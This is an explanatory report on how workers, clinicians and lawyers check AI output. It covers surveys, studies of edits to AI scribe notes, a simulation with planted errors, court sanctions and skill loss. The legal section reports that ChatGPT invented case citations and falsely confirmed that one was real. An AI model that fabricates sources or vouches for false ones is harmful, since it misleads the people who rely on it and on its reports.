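Respondents to the polls could also interpret "checking" in different ways. The 99% in the British study includes people who make quick sense checks and people who redo the whole task by hand. It also seems to include some who avoid errors by ignoring the output altogether rather than checking it. Engineers may score highly because they can often test a number with a second calculation, while a manager who asks for advice on a difficult employee has no such definite answer to compare it with.

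People probably also give answers that make them look responsible, which would inflate the number who say they verify. In the Melbourne study, employees had to admit to skipping a check, so the same bias would lower the reported share, and the true share may be higher than two in three. Lee and colleagues suggest that developers could ask users short questions inside the tool, which would at least rely less on memory. Comparing the answers with behaviour recorded in coding tools would show how accurately people describe their own behaviour.

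None of these differences is evidence of a change over time. The Melbourne team collected its answers between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), and O'Reilly's poll appeared almost two years later. It would be wrong to conclude from comparing them that checking has collapsed, or from the engineers' answers that it has recovered.

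### Checking a colleague's AI work

Founder Reports surveyed 2,078 employed Americans in April 2026 for its *AI in the Workplace Report* (2026), and 77% said they review a coworker's work more carefully when they know that AI was involved. Of those surveyed, 43% trust such work less and 20% trust it more. For the remaining 37% it makes no difference, according to Founder Reports' *AI in the Workplace Statistics for 2026*.

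Familiarity with AI did not seem to weaken this caution. Among people who use AI daily, 80% review a coworker's AI-assisted work more carefully, and the figure for everyone else works out to about 75%. Daily users have not necessarily used AI for long, but they have had plenty of opportunity to become casual about it. The result fits the code-review experiment by Khojah and colleagues, in which professionals spent longer on code labelled as AI-generated.

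However, the question concerns other people's work. A worker may suspect that a colleague pasted in an answer unread, yet trust the answers to their own prompts because they watched the AI produce them. In the same survey, 45% said they had fixed or redone a coworker's work that relied too heavily on AI. Many of those coworkers presumably didn't check well enough, and some of them may be among the 77%.

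People who repeat the figure can easily lose this distinction. According to an opinion essay in Social Europe, apparently citing this poll, 77% "now review AI-assisted work more carefully than work done by hand". This leaves out the coworkers, and "now" implies a change that the poll did not measure. The essay also includes a hypothetical example of an editor who reads accurate AI summaries for a month and gradually stops taking them in. The example fairly describes the worry about low prevalence and habit, but it is not an observed case.

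Questions about mistakes measure more directly the harm that checking should prevent. In O'Reilly's poll, 39% of workers said they had acted on AI answers that turned out to be inaccurate or unsuitable, and over half of the employees in the Melbourne study said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Both figures include only errors that someone discovered, so a worker who never checks AI answers and never hears about the resulting mistakes would honestly report none.

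## Edits and missed errors in clinical and legal work

Signed documents are better evidence of checking than workers' own reports. A hospital may keep both the AI's draft of a note and the version the doctor signed, so a researcher can see exactly what the doctor changed. The doctor is also accountable for the signed note, and so has a stronger reason to check than most volunteers in an experiment.

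Most of this evidence comes from ambient scribes, which record a doctor's conversation with a patient and draft a note for the medical record. The doctor can edit the draft before signing it. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, a commentary on these tools, warns that a doctor who is formally responsible for a note may still not check it effectively, because omissions and changes of emphasis are often hard to see in the finished text.

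### What doctors change

*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 71,173 sections of AI-drafted notes from 241 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, with the signed versions. The signed versions contained 28% fewer everyday health terms and 29% fewer clinical terms, so the clinicians mostly shortened the text.

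Editing varied widely between clinicians. Of the 207 with enough notes to classify, 175 were moderate editors, who left 5.5% of sections unchanged. Another 28 rewrote drafts heavily, and four left every section unchanged. But a section seems to count as unchanged if its numbers of medical and everyday terms stayed the same, so the four might include a clinician who only corrected a dose. Cho and colleagues give one figure per clinician for the whole pilot, which ran from December 2023 to April 2025, so the four may have stopped editing after some months or never started.

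Doctors in a Melbourne emergency department added more text to an AI scribe's drafts than they deleted. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026) studied 248 notes that 20 doctors produced over four weeks, after a week to get used to the tool. The drafts contained about 44,600 words. The doctors added 18,140 words and deleted 2,274. Three-quarters of the notes gained at least 12 words.

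The researchers also used automated text analysis to look for each addition in the transcript of the consultation. About 83% of the 872 additions were there, which means the AI had left out something that somebody said. The doctors must have noticed these gaps, so they were doing more than glancing at the drafts. They were new to the tool, though, and the company that makes it is listed among the authors' affiliations. The study's main result, a saving of 7.1 hours of documentation, also rests on the assumption that the doctors read every draft in full at 238 words a minute. Akhlaghi and colleagues did not time them.

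In a study from Irvine, *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight coders classified 713 edited passages from 200 notes. Tests, procedures and other orders appeared in 40.0% of the passages, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Changes to terminology and style were much less common. The researchers sampled only notes with edits, so the study can't show how many notes clinicians signed without editing. The same group's earlier analysis found that clinicians edited most AI-assisted notes before signing, and edited the assessment and treatment plan most heavily.

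In Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, 30 clinicians explained their edits in interviews.

| Reason for editing | Clinicians who gave it (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Making the note more professional and quicker to read | 26 |
| Adding detail that their specialty needs | 25 |
| Meeting billing, legal and evidence standards | 25 |
| Correcting factual, transcription and speaker errors | 17 |

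Some errors were serious, such as a draft that attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient. But more clinicians talked about style, completeness and paperwork than about factual mistakes.

Of the 30 clinicians interviewed, 27 had used the tool for more than 50 visits and still edited its output. This is mild evidence that experienced users do not accept everything. However, the clinicians volunteered for the interviews, and the study did not record how much they edited at the start.

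### Edits as a measure of checking

An edit doesn't always mean that the AI made a mistake. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), all affiliated with the scribe company Abridge, analysed notes from 30,000 visits in the company's records. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the AI's inputs didn't support. For instance, a doctor might add a recent lab result that nobody mentioned during the visit. Such an edit improves the note without showing that the doctor checked what the AI wrote.

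Edits also don't always improve a note. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026) found stigmatizing terms in about 21% of AI-drafted sections and in a larger share after clinicians edited them. Clinicians added such terms more often than they removed them. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that clinicians' edits also made notes more tentative overall. The clinicians may have been correcting overconfident drafts, but some of those interviewed said they also hedge to protect themselves legally.

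In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), doctors supervised an experimental AI system that had interviewed actors playing patients. They often edited its notes, mainly to shorten them, but independent evaluators found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care. A hospital that counted these edits would have seen active supervision, even though the edits had little measurable benefit.

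Signing a draft unedited is equally ambiguous, since a doctor can read a good draft closely and change nothing. Even careful readers will miss some errors, especially omissions. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But it also points out that to find an omission, a reader has to recognise something that isn't on the page. With an ambient scribe, the doctor can often check the note only against their memory of the conversation, which presumably gets worse if they sign the note hours later.

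### Editing over months of use

No published study appears to show how the share of notes signed unedited, or the time spent editing, varies with how many months a doctor has used an AI scribe. O'Kane and colleagues found that even one-off measures of editing effort are uncommon. Guo and colleagues say in their content analysis that editing may change as clinicians gain experience, but they did not measure this.

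The largest recent study of editing time, *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI-assisted and ordinary notes by the same 164 clinicians in 14 American emergency departments between May 2024 and June 2025. The typical clinician spent about ten seconds longer editing an AI-assisted note, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If clinicians had simply been signing the AI's drafts, they should have spent much less time editing them than editing their own notes.

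However, the clock started only when the clinician first typed or placed the cursor in the draft, so it missed any reading before that. It also left out any period of more than 60 seconds without keyboard or mouse activity. Kashiouris and colleagues followed clinicians into early 2026, but reported only how much they used the tool, not how long they spent editing the notes it produced. By then, 77% of active users were producing more than 40% of their notes with it.

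*Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, a non-randomized controlled trial, counted document revisions before and after physicians got an AI writing assistant. The average fell from 1.36 to 1.26 among these physicians and from 1.27 to 1.23 among physicians without the assistant, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The paper suggests that the AI did not add to the work of supervisors who review the documents, but the count would also have fallen if supervisors had started reading less closely.

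Users may edit AI drafts less over time because the drafts improve. At a New York health system, 75 health professionals could start their replies to patients from AI drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that they used 12% of the drafts at first and 20% after the system's managers refined the instructions given to the AI. Without a record of those refinements, the increase could have looked like growing complacency.

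Users can also learn to get better drafts from the AI. Several clinicians whom Guo and colleagues interviewed had changed how they talk during a visit. These clinicians now say aloud which arm a rash is on when a patient points to it, and some sum up the plan at the end so that the scribe will record it. They would have less to correct after a few months even if they read every draft as closely as before.

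Recordings of the visits could help determine whether doctors make fewer corrections because the drafts have improved or because they check them less carefully. Suppose an auditor compares 200 drafts a month with the recordings. In the first month, the auditor finds 50 errors, of which the doctors had corrected 35 before signing. In the twelfth month, the auditor finds 20 errors, of which the doctors had corrected 14. Corrections have fallen by 60%, but the doctors still catch 70% of the errors. If they had corrected only 6 of the 20, their catch rate would have dropped to 30%. A hospital would have to plan such an audit in advance because some products delete the recordings, a practice that O'Kane and colleagues describe as preferred where appropriate. The audit would also miss errors about anything the doctor knew but nobody said during the visit.

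### Patient messages with planted errors

Researchers can directly measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting some in drafts, as Biro and colleagues did in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary-care doctors from 13 clinical sites each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors.

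The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the drafts that contained errors unedited, and 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error.

If these ranges refer to individual drafts, as seems likely, only 25% to 35% of doctors caught the error in each one. Seven to nine doctors sent each wrong draft unedited, so another four to eight must have edited it and left the error in place. The share of drafts sent unedited therefore understates how often doctors missed errors, and a clinic that monitored only whether doctors edited their drafts would have counted those four to eight as careful.

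Errors were common enough to justify checking. Four of the 18 drafts were wrong, an error rate of 22%, which is far above the 4.8% at which checking became worthwhile in the earlier example. But the doctors may not have realised how common errors were, since 75% considered the drafts safe. They also knew that no real patient would receive the replies, which lowered the stakes.

The simulation shows that doctors can miss most errors in a single session, without months of growing trust beforehand. It doesn't show whether they would have missed fewer in their first week with such a tool, or more in their second year. It also had no comparison with replies the doctors wrote themselves, which would have contained some mistakes too.

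Doctors seem to treat drafts differently in real inboxes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live trials used few drafts and nearly always needed to edit the ones they used. A doctor who can ignore a poor draft may use only the better ones. But errors probably occur in fewer than one in five real drafts, which would make them easier to miss because of the low-prevalence effect.

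Deciding on an answer before seeing the AI's may help users resist wrong advice. *Beyond Time Saved*, a paper on how to evaluate AI documentation, cites a study of prescribing in which clinicians abandoned a correct initial judgement in only about 5% of cases after receiving wrong automated advice. According to the paper, such results don't transfer directly to written notes. A doctor who starts from a finished draft may never form a separate view of what the reply should contain.

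### Lawyers who cited invented cases

A lawyer who files a brief vouches for its contents. Checking whether a cited case exists takes a few minutes in a legal database, while missing an invented one can lead to a fine and public embarrassment. By the cost-benefit rule, lawyers should check nearly every citation an AI gives them. Courts have nonetheless sanctioned many lawyers who didn't, and some rulings record the lawyers' explanations.

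The best-known ruling is *Mata v. Avianca*, from a federal court in New York in 2023. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer for a passenger suing the airline, had used ChatGPT to research a brief, and it supplied cases that did not exist. Schwartz told the court that he had never used ChatGPT for legal research before and hadn't known that its answers could be false. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and got the answer yes, but this check had almost no chance of finding the error.

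Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading any of the cases. According to the ruling, LoDuca trusted the work because the two had worked together for more than 25 years. He did skip checking because of earlier good results, but they were Schwartz's rather than an AI tool's. Those results were little evidence that LoDuca could trust a brief Schwartz had researched in a completely new way.

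In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer in California used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who used it in a brief without knowing AI had been involved. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. The retired judge handling the dispute discovered the problem when he looked up cases that interested him, and he ordered the firms to pay about $31,000. Each firm may have assumed that the other had checked the citations, which can happen however long anyone has used AI.

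The third lawyer, in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), wrote a draft of an opening brief, asked ChatGPT to improve it and ran the result through other AI programs to look for errors. He did not read the final text before filing it, and said he hadn't known that AI often invents sources. A California appeals court found that 21 of the brief's 23 case quotations were fabricated and fined him $10,000.

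None of these lawyers said that months of good answers from an AI had made them careless. Schwartz and the lawyer in *Noland* both said they had been unaware of the danger, so by their own account they expected almost no errors from the start. These explanations may be self-serving, since a lawyer facing sanctions would sound worse admitting that they knew the risk and stopped checking anyway.

The rulings prove that unchecked AI output has reached courts. They can't show how common this is, because they include only the false citations that somebody noticed, and nobody has counted the AI-assisted briefs that lawyers checked properly. They also rarely establish how long a lawyer had used the tool. Even a steep rise in rulings would not show that individual lawyers check less with experience, because more lawyers could be using AI or judges could be looking harder for invented cases.

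### Loss of skill

A professional who checks every output as carefully as ever may still catch fewer errors if their skill has declined. A Polish study of colonoscopy is about this loss of skill, though it is often cited as evidence that AI makes doctors careless.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths on the video while a doctor examines the bowel. Afterwards, the centres did some examinations with AI and others without. They compared only examinations without AI, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the drop: 1.6 to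 10.5 percentage points).

The AI was off in all of these examinations, so the study could not directly measure how often the doctors checked its output. If the drop reflects a real loss of skill, these doctors would also be less able to spot a growth that the AI had failed to mark. The British breast-screening readers in the eye-tracking research, by contrast, missed cancers while the AI's marks were displayed.

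Something other than a loss of skill could explain the result. The study compared different patients at different times, and did not randomly assign centres to introduce AI. The centres also did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill for doctors who had each already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

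A researcher could distinguish a loss of skill from a loss of checking by giving professionals an AI draft that contains an error and telling only half of them that there is one. If the informed half usually find the error and the others don't, the others have the skill but aren't checking closely enough. If even the informed half can't find it, reminders to check more carefully won't help, and they need practice doing the work without AI. Repeating the test with the same people every few months would show whether their skill, their checking or both had declined.
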